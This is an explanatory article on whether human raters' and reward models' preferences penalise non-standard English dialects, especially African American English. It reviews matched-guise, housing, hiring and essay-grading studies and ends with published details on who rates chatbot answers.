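# Dialect, register and preference ratings: whose language reward models favour

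## What are dialect, register and preference rating?

A reward model is a program that scores the answers of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In the simplest setup, paid raters see two answers to the same question and say which is better, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then use its scores to adjust the language model. Raters judge wording as well as content, so their preferences about ways of writing can also affect the scores.

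For over sixty years, sociolinguists, who study how language varies with social life, have run matched-guise experiments, in which people rate the same speaker or message in two dialects. They have found that the dialect changes how competent the speaker seems. A newer question is whether this prejudice passes from raters into reward models, and from there into chatbots.

### Varieties, dialects and registers

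Linguists use *variety* for any form of a language that a group shares, whether or not schools teach it. The word is useful because it is neutral, whereas "dialect" in everyday speech often suggests something inferior. As a technical term, *dialect* is neutral too. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022), a toolkit for testing language software on different Englishes, defines it as a set of linguistic features that tend to occur together across a group of speakers. By that definition everybody, including newsreaders, speaks a dialect.

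*Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016), an early study of dialect on Twitter, describes dialects as differing from a standard in sentence structure, sounds and vocabulary. An *accent* is only the difference in sounds. Most of an accent disappears in writing, but some survives because people spell the way they talk. The study found messages with *iont* for "I don't" and *talmbout* for "talking about".

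*Register* is the way one speaker's language changes with the situation. A nurse writes one way in a patient's notes and another way to a friend. Dialect depends mainly on who is speaking, and a person can be formal or casual in any dialect. But readers easily confuse the two. Someone who has met a dialect only in song lyrics and text messages may mistake its grammar for carelessness.

The *standard variety* of a language is the one that schools, publishers and governments treat as correct. In the United States, this is Standard American English (SAE). A non-standard variety has its own consistent grammar, but those institutions do not treat it as the norm. The difference between them is social. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, uses the linguist Rosina Lippi-Green's phrase "myth of the standard language" for the belief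 that one variety is inherently more correct than the rest.

A speaker of SAE says *Sue sings every morning*. A speaker of African American English (AAE), the variety with roots in Black American communities, can say *Sue be singing every morning*. In Indian English the sentence can be *Sue is singing every morning*. *Wider range of uses of progressive be + V-ing than in StE*, an entry in the online atlas of English varieties eWAVE, classes this use of the *-ing* form for habits as pervasive or obligatory in Indian English. Speakers of Indian English also use the form with verbs of knowing, as in eWAVE's example *We are knowing each other*. All three sentences about Sue describe the same habit, but an SAE reader who knows neither of the other varieties is likely to take the AAE and Indian English sentences as mistakes.

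### The rules of habitual "be"

In AAE, the *be* in *Sue be singing* signals that something happens regularly. Linguists call it habitual *be*. It is a separate marker, though it can look like a failed attempt at *is*. APiCS's *Survey chapter* on AAE, part of an atlas of language structures, translates *Sue be singing* as "Sue usually sings" and *Sue be at the grocery store* as "Sue is often at the grocery store".

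AAE has rules for where the marker *be* can appear. Speakers can say *Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands*, meaning that churches usually put them there, but not *The baptismal pool be behind the choir stands*, because a single pool doesn't change location. To form a negative, they put *don't* before *be* (*Sue don't be singing*). They can open a question with *do* (*Do Sue be singing?*), but they cannot move *be* to the front as SAE speakers move *is*.

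Children learn this early. UMass describes an experiment in which Janice Jackson, then a doctoral student there, showed children a picture of Cookie Monster sick in bed without cookies while Elmo ate some nearby. When Jackson asked "Who be eating cookies?", Black children chose Cookie Monster, who habitually eats them, and white children tended to point to Elmo. When she asked "Who is eating cookies?", the Black children chose Elmo, so they could distinguish the two meanings at age five or six. Merriam-Webster's *Invariant 'Be'*, a dictionary note that retells the study, groups the children by the variety they spoke, which is a better description because race is only a rough guide to who speaks AAE.

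UMass notes that SAE speakers generally take *He be reading* to mean "He is reading". A rater who does not know AAE could misread a correct answer and mark it down as inaccurate, even if they don't dislike the way it was written.

AAE also has negative concord, in which several negative words express a single negation, so *I don't never have no problems* means "I don't ever have any problems". Made-up examples pack such features more densely than conversation does. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) had a linguist mark five well-known features, including habitual *be* and negative concord, in 100 short excerpts from interviews with AAE speakers. Of these excerpts, 37 had none of the five. A test that puts several such features in every sentence therefore uses them more often than many users would.

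### Why the research centres on AAE

Most of the early work on dialect in language technology used AAE, though any non-standard variety could serve to test a reward model. Blodgett and colleagues chose AAE because millions of people speak it, sociolinguists had already described it in detail, and its use is tied to particular communities, which let the researchers look for it by matching tweets to census data. Sociolinguists began describing AAE half a century ago. According to ORAAL's *What is African American Language?*, a public resource on the variety, the US Office of Education funded some of the founding studies because it wanted to know how AAE related to performance at school. Researchers today can use published grammars and a public collection of more than 220 recorded interviews, resources that few other non-standard varieties have.

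*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) cites research on discrimination against AAE speakers in education, housing, employment and criminal justice. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) chose AAE for *Rejected Dialects*, a study of reward models, partly because people who do not speak it often hear it as obscene or offensive, on top of the usual view of a dialect as incorrect.

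Later work covers more dialects. Ziems and colleagues wrote rules that convert SAE into approximations of 50 English dialects. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026), a paper on Arabic, reviews evidence of bias against Indian, Singaporean and Appalachian English and against Bavarian German. Results for AAE may not hold for these varieties, because AAE is tied to a history of American racism that Bavarian, for example, is not.

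Researchers also disagree about what to call the variety. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a survey of research on bias in language technology, lists three names in general use: African American English, African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and African American Language (AAL). The choice can reflect a difference in scope. In definitions that ORAAL has collected, the linguist John Rickford reserves "Vernacular" for the non-standard forms of casual conversation, because African Americans also speak standard varieties. ORAAL prefers "Language" as a broad term for all language use in African American communities. Erica Britt and Tracey Weldon keep "English" because most speakers think of themselves as speaking English.

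SAE has other names too. Mire and colleagues call it White Mainstream English, to draw attention to whose speech became the norm, and De Timmerman and colleagues call it Mainstream American English. AAE, AAVE and AAL are similar enough to treat as the same when comparing experiments, and so are the names for SAE.

### How ratings shape a model

In *pretraining*, developers have a language model predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous quantity of writing and adjust it after its errors. The model learns facts and grammar this way, along with patterns in who writes what and how. At this stage it continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers *fine-tune* it on example answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, explains that the model learns from these examples to produce answers in the right form.

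The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard procedure. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to a question, people rate the answers by ranking or comparing them, and developers train a reward model to predict which one people prefer. The reward model can then score any answer, including those no person has read. In the last step, called *preference tuning*, developers have the language model answer many more questions and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original fine-tuned model.

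Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the compared pairs without a separate reward model. Companies also usually repeat the procedure, gathering new ratings and training new reward models as the product changes, so a bias in the ratings can enter at each round.

Some ratings now come from an *AI judge*, a language model that receives a question with two answers and returns a verdict. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists these verdicts among the common forms of preference data, but warns that while they are easy to produce in bulk, they may carry over the judge's biases. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) used both an off-the-shelf language model and a specially trained reward model to predict which of two websites people would prefer. The off-the-shelf judge needs no training data, but a reward model with enough relevant data can be more accurate and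 cheaper to run. The researchers gave the off-the-shelf judge every pair twice, with the order reversed, because AI judges are known to favour an answer for its position. Dialect could be another irrelevant feature that affects their verdicts.

Some tasks need no judge of either kind, because a computer can check whether a program runs or a sum is right. *What Broke & Why* reports that developers often skip preference tuning entirely when they train models for reasoning and agent work that can be checked this way. The check gives the same result whatever dialect surrounds the code. The concern about dialect therefore applies most to answers that have no automatic test, such as advice, explanations and letters.

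### One question, two answers

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot when to phone the housing office. An answer in SAE reads: *Call before noon. The staff are usually at lunch after twelve, and nobody answers the phone.* The same answer in AAE, with habitual *be* and negative concord, reads: *Call before noon. The staff be at lunch after twelve, and don't nobody answer the phone.* A rater sees both answers and has to say which is better, although the advice is identical.

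A rater could vote for the SAE answer out of contempt for AAE speakers, because they misread *be*, or because the AAE answer feels too casual for official business. The rater may also be following instructions. Ugwuanyi argues that developers typically tell raters to put correctness and consistency first, and that this favours standard English. The recorded vote is the same in every case. Even when raters write down their reasons, the dominant method of training an AI judge on their choices ignores those reasons. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that this method rewards the judge only for reaching the same final verdict.

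Prejudice can affect users through this vote only if several conditions are met. One is that the rater thinks less of the AAE answer because of its dialect. Matched-guise experiments make that plausible, but they mostly concern judgments of people, and a rater knows that a machine wrote the answer.

That reaction then has to change the rating. A rater may notice the dialect and judge the answers on content anyway, or declare a tie if the form allows it. The ratings must also include pairs like this one, which is far from certain. When De Timmerman and colleagues had three model set-ups continue conversations between AAE speakers, all three produced less AAE than the people had. If both answers in nearly every pair are in SAE, raters get few chances to vote against AAE, and any prejudice would have to affect the ratings indirectly, for instance through a preference for formal over casual wording.

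The reward model must then learn the pattern and apply it to new answers. A consistent preference among raters will probably affect its scores, but a few votes scattered among thousands about accuracy or length may not. Mire and colleagues examined this link, noting that little was known about the role of preference data and reward models in bias against AAE. A low score for AAE does not by itself show that the raters were biased, because developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, which may already have had the bias.

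Finally, the lower score must influence preference tuning strongly enough to change what the chatbot writes. Direct preference optimization does without a separate reward model but still learns from raters' preferences. When an AI judge replaces the rater, comparing two answers side by side may increase the dialect bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports such an effect, but it measured the stereotypes that models attach to texts rather than their choices between answers.

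## What do people infer about competence from the way someone speaks or writes?

People judge a stranger's education and intelligence after a few sentences, partly by the stranger's accent and grammar. In experiments in several countries, listeners rated speakers of a standard variety as more educated or competent than speakers of a non-standard one, even when both said the same thing. The size of the difference depends on the trait being rated, the listener and the setting. Most of these experiments used recorded voices, but the raters who compare chatbot answers read text, so the smaller body of research on writing is closer to their task.

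### How the matched-guise test works

In 1950s Montreal, an English-speaking minority held a disproportionate share of the well-paid jobs, and French speakers had to learn English to advance. The psychologist Wallace Lambert and his colleagues wanted to know how the two groups saw each other, but asking directly risked getting polite answers. Their indirect method, published in 1960 in *Evaluational reactions to spoken languages*, became the usual way to study attitudes to language.

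The researchers translated a passage of French philosophical prose, about two and a half minutes long, into fluent English. Four bilingual men each recorded both versions, and each man's two recordings are called his *guises*. Two other men recorded one version each as fillers, which made ten recordings. According to the original instructions, quoted in Soukup's *On matching speaker (dis)guises*, the researchers alternated French and English, kept each man's two guises as far apart as they could, and told listeners to expect ten male voices. They did not mention that some men would read twice.

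After each recording, the listeners rated the speaker on traits such as intelligence and dependability, on six-point scales from "very little" to "very much". The researchers then subtracted each man's French rating from his English one. In a thesis that followed up the experiment, *Evaluational Reactions to English, Canadian French and European French Voices*, Preston (1963) gives the example of a score of +3 for intelligence, which means that one listener judged the man three points more intelligent in English than in French. The man and the message were the same in both recordings, so the researchers attributed the difference to the language.

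The listeners were 130 students. The English speakers among them favoured the English guises, and the French Canadians did too, rating the French guises lower on many traits, though not on kindness. In *Thirty Years After Bill 101*, Kircher (2014) explains this with a theory from social psychology that groups with less power often adopt the wider society's low opinion of them.

The students' ratings were only slightly related to the attitudes they reported when asked directly. Lambert and colleagues concluded that the ratings reflected a stereotype common to the whole community. A rater who sincerely reports no dislike of a group could therefore still mark down its way of speaking.

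Preston faulted the design because all the English guises were middle-class Montreal English, while the French ones ranged from Parisian French to a low-status rural variety. Some of the penalty for French may therefore have been a penalty for social class. For the follow-up, Preston used eight speakers, half of them women, and made sure they all sounded educated in both languages. The listeners were 80 English Canadian and 92 French Canadian students.

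The new results were more mixed. English Canadians rated the French Canadian women as more intelligent and ambitious when they spoke French. French Canadians rated the same women as less intelligent in French, but generally rated speakers of European French higher in French than in English. Significant differences between two speakers were almost twice as common as those between one speaker's two guises, so the individual voice mattered more than the language. Preston had proposed in advance that such a result would suggest that attitudes to the two groups were not very strong.

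### When listeners know it is the same speaker

A preference rater usually knows that both answers came from a machine, so it matters whether the effect depends on imagining two different people. Lambert and colleagues did not tell their listeners that they would hear the same speaker more than once, but Soukup points out that they never gave a reason for this. In 2012 Soukup told 123 students at the University of Vienna that they would hear three speakers twice each, presenting the same one-minute text on genetically engineered food once in standard Austrian German and once in Upper Austrian dialect. The students rated each version on 22 five-point scales.

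They still gave the two versions different ratings. The averages below show the standard guise first and the dialect guise second.

| Trait | Woman K | Woman S | Man M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educated | 4.09 / 3.27 | 3.42 / 2.95 | 3.78 / 2.90 |
| Competent | 4.02 / 3.44 | 3.28 / 3.34 | 3.70 / 3.28 |
| Honest | 3.70 / 4.12 | 3.43 / 4.14 | 3.78 / 4.25 |
| Natural | 3.27 / 4.13 | 2.37 / 4.26 | 2.87 / 4.43 |

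All three speakers sounded less educated in dialect. Soukup reports the size of this gap as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. It was 1.1 for two of the speakers and 0.5 for the third; by convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Dialect also lowered competence ratings for K and M, but made no significant difference for S, whose standard German struck some students as unpleasant.

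So people can know that two messages have the same source and still react to the variety. But Soukup asked how the speakers would come across to a public audience, and some students may have been reporting a stereotype they did not share. The standard version also always came first. The students were still rating human beings, whom they could imagine having an education.

### Status and solidarity

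Researchers usually divide such traits into *status*, which covers education, intelligence and competence, and *solidarity*, which covers warmth, honesty and a sense that the speaker is one of us. In Soukup's experiment, listeners rated the dialect speakers lower on status and higher on solidarity. The speakers sounded less educated but more honest, relaxed and natural. They also sounded coarser.

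Americans show a similar split towards British speakers. In *Accent and Social Class Effects on Status and Solidarity Evaluations*, 60 undergraduates heard men with standard British or standard American accents and rated the British speakers higher on status and lower on solidarity. The researchers also presented each man as either middle-class or lower-class, and the middle-class label had the same two effects, which suggests that listeners treat accent partly as information about class.

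Even listeners who are familiar with an accent can rate it lower on status. In *Regional language effects on accent perception and language attitude*, a 2026 study of learners of English in mainland China, Cantonese speakers rated Cantonese-accented English lower on status and competence, though they found it attractive.

This trade of status for warmth is common but not universal. In Montreal, English was at first rated higher on both. Acheme and Cionea (2022), in *Oh, I like Your Accent*, found that accent affected how 670 people in the United States rated speakers' status, solidarity and *dynamism* (how lively a speaker seems). *Where does a ‘foreign’ accent matter* compared Dutch-accented English with standard British and American English among German, Spanish and Singaporean listeners, and found no significant overall effect of accent on status. The effect varied with the listeners'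 country and whether they heard a lecture, an audio tour or a job pitch.

Fuertes and colleagues (2012) pooled 20 studies that compared standard accents with foreign or minority ones, and concluded that accents have powerful effects on how people see a speaker. The difference in ratings was particularly large when the standard was the accent of American network television. The researchers who ran the original studies chose the traits to be rated, and pooled results over-represent the varieties that researchers expected people to stigmatise.

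Sociolinguists use the term *covert prestige* for the value that a non-standard variety has within a community whose members may not admit to it. In the classic example, Peter Trudgill asked people in Norwich, England, which pronunciations they used and compared their answers with recordings. Many men claimed to use more non-standard forms than they did, which suggests they wanted to sound that way. They would probably still have called the standard forms "better English" if asked.

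Covert prestige could be hard to detect in preference ratings. A rater choosing the better explanation of a tax form is mainly judging competence, where the standard dialect has the advantage. The same rater might prefer a friend's dialect for a joke or consolation. If raters are asked only which answer is better, their ratings cannot separate perceived competence from liking for a dialect, so they don't show a general liking for the standard.

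These attitudes can change with the social order. According to Kircher, Quebec's Charter of the French Language made French the main language of work and education in 1977. In a matched-guise experiment seven years later, French speakers rated the two languages equally on solidarity, having earlier favoured English, but they still gave English more status. In Kircher's own experiment in 2007, 147 young Montrealers also gave English more status. In a questionnaire, the same people recognised that an attachment to French was socially desirable, but the matched guises showed warmer feelings towards English. The direct and indirect methods gave different results, as they had in 1960.

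### From impressions to decisions

Ratings on a scale have no direct consequences for the speaker, but landlords may act on what they hear. The linguist John Baugh, who is African American and grew up speaking several varieties of English, began to suspect discrimination over the telephone while looking for an apartment around San Francisco. Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh (1999) tested this suspicion with a field experiment, reported in *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification*.

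Baugh telephoned each landlord three times, once each in AAE, Chicano English (a variety associated with Mexican American communities) and SAE, in random order and at least half an hour apart. He used a different name and return number for each dialect, but began every call with the same sentence, "Hello, I'm calling about the apartment you have advertised in the paper." The table shows the percentage of calls that led to an appointment in each of five areas, and the Black share of each area's population in the 1990 census.

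| Area | AAE | Chicano English | SAE | Black residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Palo Alto | 79.3 | 61.9 | 57.6 | 42.9 |
| Oakland | 72.0 | 58.3 | 68.7 | 43.9 |
| San Francisco | 63.5 | 53.2 | 71.9 | 10.9 |
| Palo Alto | 48.3 | 31.9 | 63.1 | 2.9 |
| Woodside | 28.7 | 21.8 | 70.1 | 0.3 |

Baugh's calls to landlords in Standard American English (SAE) succeeded roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the time in every area. In Woodside, which was almost 95 per cent white, his calls in African American English (AAE) succeeded less than half as often. In East Palo Alto, his AAE calls succeeded more often than his SAE calls. If landlords had simply thought AAE speakers less competent, they would have turned them down everywhere, so they seem more likely to have been deciding who belonged in the neighbourhood.

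The opening sentence was grammatical SAE in all three voices, so landlords could react to sound alone from the start. In a second experiment, 421 Stanford students heard Baugh's voices mixed with those of 20 other speakers and guessed each speaker's ethnicity and sex. They identified each of his three guises correctly more than 80% of the time. The guises were therefore probably convincing, but Baugh knew the hypothesis and could still have sounded friendlier in one voice than another.

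Text does not carry most of these cues. An AAE speaker who sends a landlord an unsigned sentence in standard English may reveal nothing about their ethnicity. The housing results show that people treat a speaker differently when they recognise the speaker's dialect, but the effect may be larger or smaller in writing.

### Job interviews in Britain

The most detailed recent evidence on competence comes from Britain. In *Accent Bias Report 2020*, Levon, Sharma and colleagues (2020) studied hiring, particularly in law. For *Accent Bias in Britain's Attitudes to voices*, over 1,000 members of the public heard ten mock answers from law firm interviews, in five accents, and rated each speaker's suitability for the job. The accents included Received Pronunciation (RP), the traditional prestige accent of England; Estuary English, from London and the south-east; and Multicultural London English, which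 developed among young people in the city's ethnically mixed neighbourhoods.

Levon, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Accent bias and perceptions of professional competence in England*, found persistent bias against some of the accents, above all southern working-class ones. The listener's age and what the speaker said also mattered. Cardoso, Levon and colleagues studied differences between individuals with the same accent, using two speakers per accent and 1,015 listeners. Because of such differences, a single recording can't represent a whole variety, as Preston's results had suggested and Soukup found with speaker S.

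A preference for RP would do limited harm if listeners could still tell which candidates knew the law. *Accent Bias in Britain's Attitudes at work* therefore varied the quality of the answers as well as the accent. The researchers wrote a good and a poor answer to each of ten questions, including one on the difference between contract and tort, and other legal professionals checked the written versions first. All the answers used standard grammar and a formal register. Then 61 lawyers and recruiters each heard ten recordings, two in each accent, and rated the answer, the candidate's knowledge and whether they would recommend hiring the candidate.

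The design can separate a general preference for an accent from a failure to recognise a good answer, and a study of preference raters would need a similar one. On the whole, the lawyers followed the quality of the answers rather than the accents. Levon saw the project as a hopeful sign that people can keep automatic associations out of their judgment. But the lawyers were experienced professionals who knew they were taking part in a study, and they were rating short answers to technical questions, where it is easy to hear whether a speaker knows the subject.

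Several other conditions reduce accent bias. Queen Mary University of London's *Could accent bias harm your job prospects* reports that confidence and technical knowledge change how listeners perceive a candidate. Of the measures the team tried, raising awareness of accent bias did most to narrow the gap between RP and the two London accents. Bias often vanished among people strongly motivated not to seem prejudiced. Some older listeners from the South and the Midlands had little of that motivation and kept marking the London accents down.

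Queen Mary University of London also describes a survey in which more than 800 people rated the names of 38 accents for prestige and pleasantness, repeating surveys from 1970 and 2005. People showed more bias towards these names than towards real voices in a professional setting. Someone can look down on "a Birmingham accent" in the abstract but still be fair to a person from Birmingham who answers well. *Dynamic Sociolinguistic Processing* (Levon, Sharma and Ye, 2022) tracked in real time how impressions develop while a person talks.

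Spence, Hornsey and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Accent Right for the Job*, combined 139 results from hiring studies and found that people considered candidates with standard accents more hireable, with a *d* of 0.47. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen standard speaker would be rated more hireable than an equally qualified non-standard speaker about 63 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no bias. A bias of this size would be obvious in a large employer's statistics, though a single interviewer might never notice it.

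The same meta-analysis compared two explanations for the penalty. One is that listeners who have trouble understanding an accent may worry about how the candidate will communicate at work. The other is that listeners are prejudiced against outsiders. Differences in how easily people understood the candidates did not account for the penalty, which supports the prejudice explanation. But *Freie Universität Berlin's New Meta-Analysis Shows That Having a Dialect or Accent May Disadvantage Applicants* reports that non-standard speakers fared no better when the interviewer was also a non-standard speaker, which a simple version of that explanation would not predict. The finding is consistent with Lambert's Montreal results, where people judged their own group by the prestige of the standard variety.

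### What changes when people read

Soukup counted at least 36 matched-guise studies published between 2000 and 2010, and only six used written guises. A written guise can show dialect only through grammar, spelling and vocabulary. Readers can also reread a sentence to look for faults, and most learned at school to treat non-standard grammar in writing as a mistake.

Essay grading is perhaps the closest human equivalent of preference rating. Graders read an answer, follow instructions on what counts as good, and turn a mixed impression into one verdict. In *Linguistic discrimination in writing assessment*, David Johnson and Lewis VanBrackle (2012) studied graders of a writing exam that the state of Georgia required its college students to take. The graders had been trained to judge the whole essay, weighing content and development as well as style and mechanics.

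Johnson and VanBrackle compared graders' reactions to features typical of AAE, errors typical of people learning English as a second language, and errors made by SAE speakers. Graders treated the AAE features most harshly and were lenient with the learners' errors, which suggests that they were not simply counting departures from the standard. They may have excused the learners' errors as a normal part of learning English, but taken AAE grammar as a sign that a native speaker had not bothered to learn the rules. Some AAE features may also have been more noticeable on the page, and it is impossible to tell from a grade alone what the grader was thinking.

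Readers also mark writers down for mistakes, which are different from dialect features such as habitual *be* in AAE. In *If You're House Is Still Available, Send Me an Email*, Julie Boland and Robin Queen (2016) had people read emails from strangers answering an ad for a housemate. Some emails had no errors, while others contained typos such as *teh* for *the* or confused words that sound alike, such as *your* and *you're*. Readers then rated the writer on a scale that included intelligence and friendliness.

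Both kinds of mistake lowered the ratings. The reader's age and education made no difference, but personality did, and less agreeable readers were harsher on confusions like *your* and *you're*. These words sound the same, so confusing them is penalised only in writing. A reader might penalise a dialect spelling such as *iont* twice, once for the dialect and once for what looks like a mistake. This is a guess, because Boland and Queen did not test dialect.

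The housemate experiment asked readers about a person, whereas the Georgia graders scored a text. The graders' harshness therefore suggests that the effect of a dialect can carry over from impressions of people to scores for their writing, as it would have to for dialect to influence preference ratings.

### Formal is not the same as competent

An experiment that changes the dialect may change the register by accident. Register also affects perceived competence, and more elaborate wording does not always make someone seem more competent.

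The best-known research began in courtrooms. For *Speech style and impression formation in a court setting* (1978), Bonnie Erickson, Allan Lind and colleagues prepared two versions of the same witness testimony. The "powerless" version was full of hesitations, very polite forms, hedges such as *sort of* and *I think*, and intensifiers such as *very*. The "powerful" version gave the same facts directly. People who heard or read the testimony generally found the direct witness more credible and likeable.

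All the features in the powerless version are standard English. A professor of English can say *I think it was, sort of, about six o'clock*, and the hedges may be honest if the professor is unsure of the time. Readers who reward confident wording are treating it as a sign of knowledge, but it is an unreliable one. The polite forms in the powerless version also add formality, and in this experiment that version was judged less credible.

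Long words can also make a writer seem less intelligent. In *Consequences of erudite vernacular utilized irrespective of necessity*, Daniel Oppenheimer (2006) took personal essays from graduate school applications and replaced many of the words with their longest alternatives in a thesaurus. Readers judged the writers of the altered essays less intelligent. Words taken from a thesaurus may not quite fit, so Oppenheimer also put shorter words into a dissertation abstract that was already complex. Readers thought the author of the simpler version more intelligent.

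Oppenheimer's explanation is *processing fluency*, the ease with which people take something in. Readers who struggle with a text tend to blame the writer. A hard-to-read font also made an essay's author seem less intelligent. But when the difficulty had an obvious outside cause, a printer low on toner, the effect reversed and the author seemed more intelligent.

Fluency, or how easily people process language, could explain part of the reaction to written dialect, because a reader who has rarely seen AAE in writing will read it more slowly. If so, readers who grew up with AAE should penalize it less. The hiring studies count against fluency as the main explanation, but they concern speech. To test it in writing, a researcher could compare an AAE answer with an SAE answer that is equally slow to read. If the AAE answer still scored lower, reading difficulty could not fully explain the gap.

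### Hearing the speaker or hearing the language

In *Unsettling race and language* (2017), which builds on their article *Undoing Appropriateness* (2015), Jonathan Rosa and Nelson Flores reject the assumption behind all of these experiments, that listeners react to features of language such as a vowel, a verb or a long word. They argue that institutions have taught people to hear racialised speakers (those whom society treats primarily as members of a race) as deficient, whatever they say. A white student who picks up some Spanish seems accomplished, while a Latino student who has spoken both languages since childhood may seem to lack a proper command of either.

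If Rosa and Flores are right, changing dialect offers a speaker limited protection. Schools often tell Black children that standard American English will bring them opportunities, but Rosa and Flores reply that listeners can find new faults in a speaker whose grammar is standard. In their view the problem is how people listen, so researchers should study the habits of listeners and institutions instead of trying to fix the speaker's grammar.

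In an experiment published in 1992, Donald Rubin played American students the same recorded lecture by a native speaker of English while they looked at a photograph of the supposed lecturer, who appeared either white or Asian. Students who saw the Asian face tended to report a foreign accent, and they understood less of the lecture. But Kevin McGowan (2015), in *Social expectation improves speech perception in noise*, found that people made out Chinese-accented English more accurately when they saw a Chinese face than when they saw a white one. Some of the loss of comprehension in Rubin's experiment could therefore come from a mismatch between face and voice rather than from contempt.

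The two accounts predict different results if a researcher varies the language and the writer's supposed identity separately. Suppose readers see the same advice in SAE or in AAE, with a profile that presents its writer as either Black or white. If readers react only to linguistic features, each version will score the same under both profiles. If Rosa and Flores are right, the SAE version will score lower when readers believe the writer is Black. The drop in score from SAE to AAE could also be larger or smaller for a Black writer than for a white one, which would mean that readers combine the two cues.

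The evidence so far suggests that listeners judge competence both from the language itself and from who they think is speaking. Soukup's speakers were all Austrians, and each sounded less educated in dialect than in the standard. In Rubin's experiment, judgments changed even though the language stayed the same. Purnell and colleagues' study cannot separate the two effects, because the landlords Baugh called had to infer his ethnicity from his voice and may have reacted to either the ethnicity or the voice itself.

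A chatbot's answer has no face or surname, so a rater can associate it with Black speakers only through its words. A low rating for an answer in African American English (AAE) could therefore reflect dislike of the grammar or dislike of the people it brings to mind. Researchers can separate the two by adding an identity label. Some have done the same with language models, testing them either by naming a group or by showing only its dialect.

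## Who rates model answers, and does wording sway them?

Developers have published details about few of their raters. Most of those described hold university degrees, and Meta tested candidates on grammar and writing style before accepting them. Experiments with similar paid workers suggest that wording affects their judgments. Workers miss more factual errors in confident text, and they call fewer tweets in African American English (AAE) offensive when they know which dialect they are reading. But none of these experiments asked people to choose between two versions of the same chatbot answer, each in a different dialect.

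### Who the raters are

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people to talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. They also compared these people with the raters in five earlier projects. OpenAI ran two of them, one on summarising text and one on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Anthropic ran another two, one on a chat assistant and one on *red teaming*, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful answers. DeepMind ran the fifth, on a dialogue agent. The table gives percentages of the people surveyed in each project.

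| Project | People surveyed | US | UK | Black | University degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries | 21 | 60 | 7 | not given | 85 |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | 19 | 17 | 0 | 10.5 | 89 |
| Anthropic, assistant | 28 | 100 | 0 | 3.6 | 71 |
| Anthropic, red teaming | 115 | 100 | 0 | 8.7 | 64 |
| DeepMind, dialogue agent | 533 | 0 | 100 | 4.0 | 100 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 26 | 23 | 8.1 | 59 |

Some of these percentages represent very few people. Of the 28 people who together supplied more than 80 per cent of the feedback for Anthropic's assistant, one was Black. For InstructGPT, two of 19 raters were Black. Few of these raters are likely to have grown up speaking AAE.

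Of the five earlier groups, the InstructGPT raters came from the widest range of countries. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Of those who answered a survey, 22 per cent were from the Philippines and 22 per cent from Bangladesh, more than from the United States. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) described OpenAI's summary raters as more likely to be white and American. A rater in Manila or Dhaka may never have come across habitual *be*, and could take it for a learner's error.

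Developers seldom publish their raters' first language. PRISM is an exception. Of its participants, 59 per cent were native speakers of English and another 27 per cent called themselves fluent. But "native speaker" covers people from Glasgow, Johannesburg and Atlanta, and Kirk and colleagues have no information about which varieties of English their participants used, so no one can check whether AAE speakers in the dataset rated answers differently from anyone else.

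Ratings can depend on who the raters are. Black Americans tend to rate the same email as more polite, and the same online comment as more offensive, than other Americans do. Ratings from a pool with only one or two Black raters will hardly reflect such a difference.

Some newer datasets come with more information about their raters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of ratings, lists raters' countries for each kind of task. People in India made up 2.8 per cent of the raters for general questions but 19.9 per cent for programming. Of the general raters, 10.8 per cent were in Canada and none were in Nigeria or Kenya. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who were paid $28 to $90 an hour depending on their country and education. Country is still a poor substitute for dialect, since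 Americans speak many dialects.

Commercial developers disclose less. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) complain that all the major companies obscure how they collect human feedback, arguably in part to avoid scrutiny of poor working conditions. For some models, human raters also matter less than they once did. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) examined four chat models, three of which developers had tuned on ratings from GPT-4.

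### Tests of grammar and style

According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), raters are usually expected to have a good education and excellent English. Developers rarely publish how they check this, but *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open models, describes the process step by step.

Candidates took four tests. The first lasted 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Candidates needed 90 per cent on its first part to continue, and an average score of 4 on the other two parts to pass. The second had 42 questions covering sensitive topics, answer ranking and answer writing, and candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria 80 per cent of the time. In the third, they graded and ranked answers to 31 questions, and passed if they agreed with the preferences of Meta's team on more than 26. In the fourth, they wrote answers to at least six prompts,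 and Meta's staff judged whether the answers were ready to use.

Meta does not state which variety of English the grammar section tested, but it was almost certainly a standard one. Passing it shows that a person knows standard grammar, as many AAE speakers do, and knowing it doesn't make anyone look down on other dialects. But the test would have turned away people who write fluently in a non-standard variety and make mistakes in the standard one. Everyone who passed also learned that the employer cared about correct grammar, and they may have remembered this when comparing answers.

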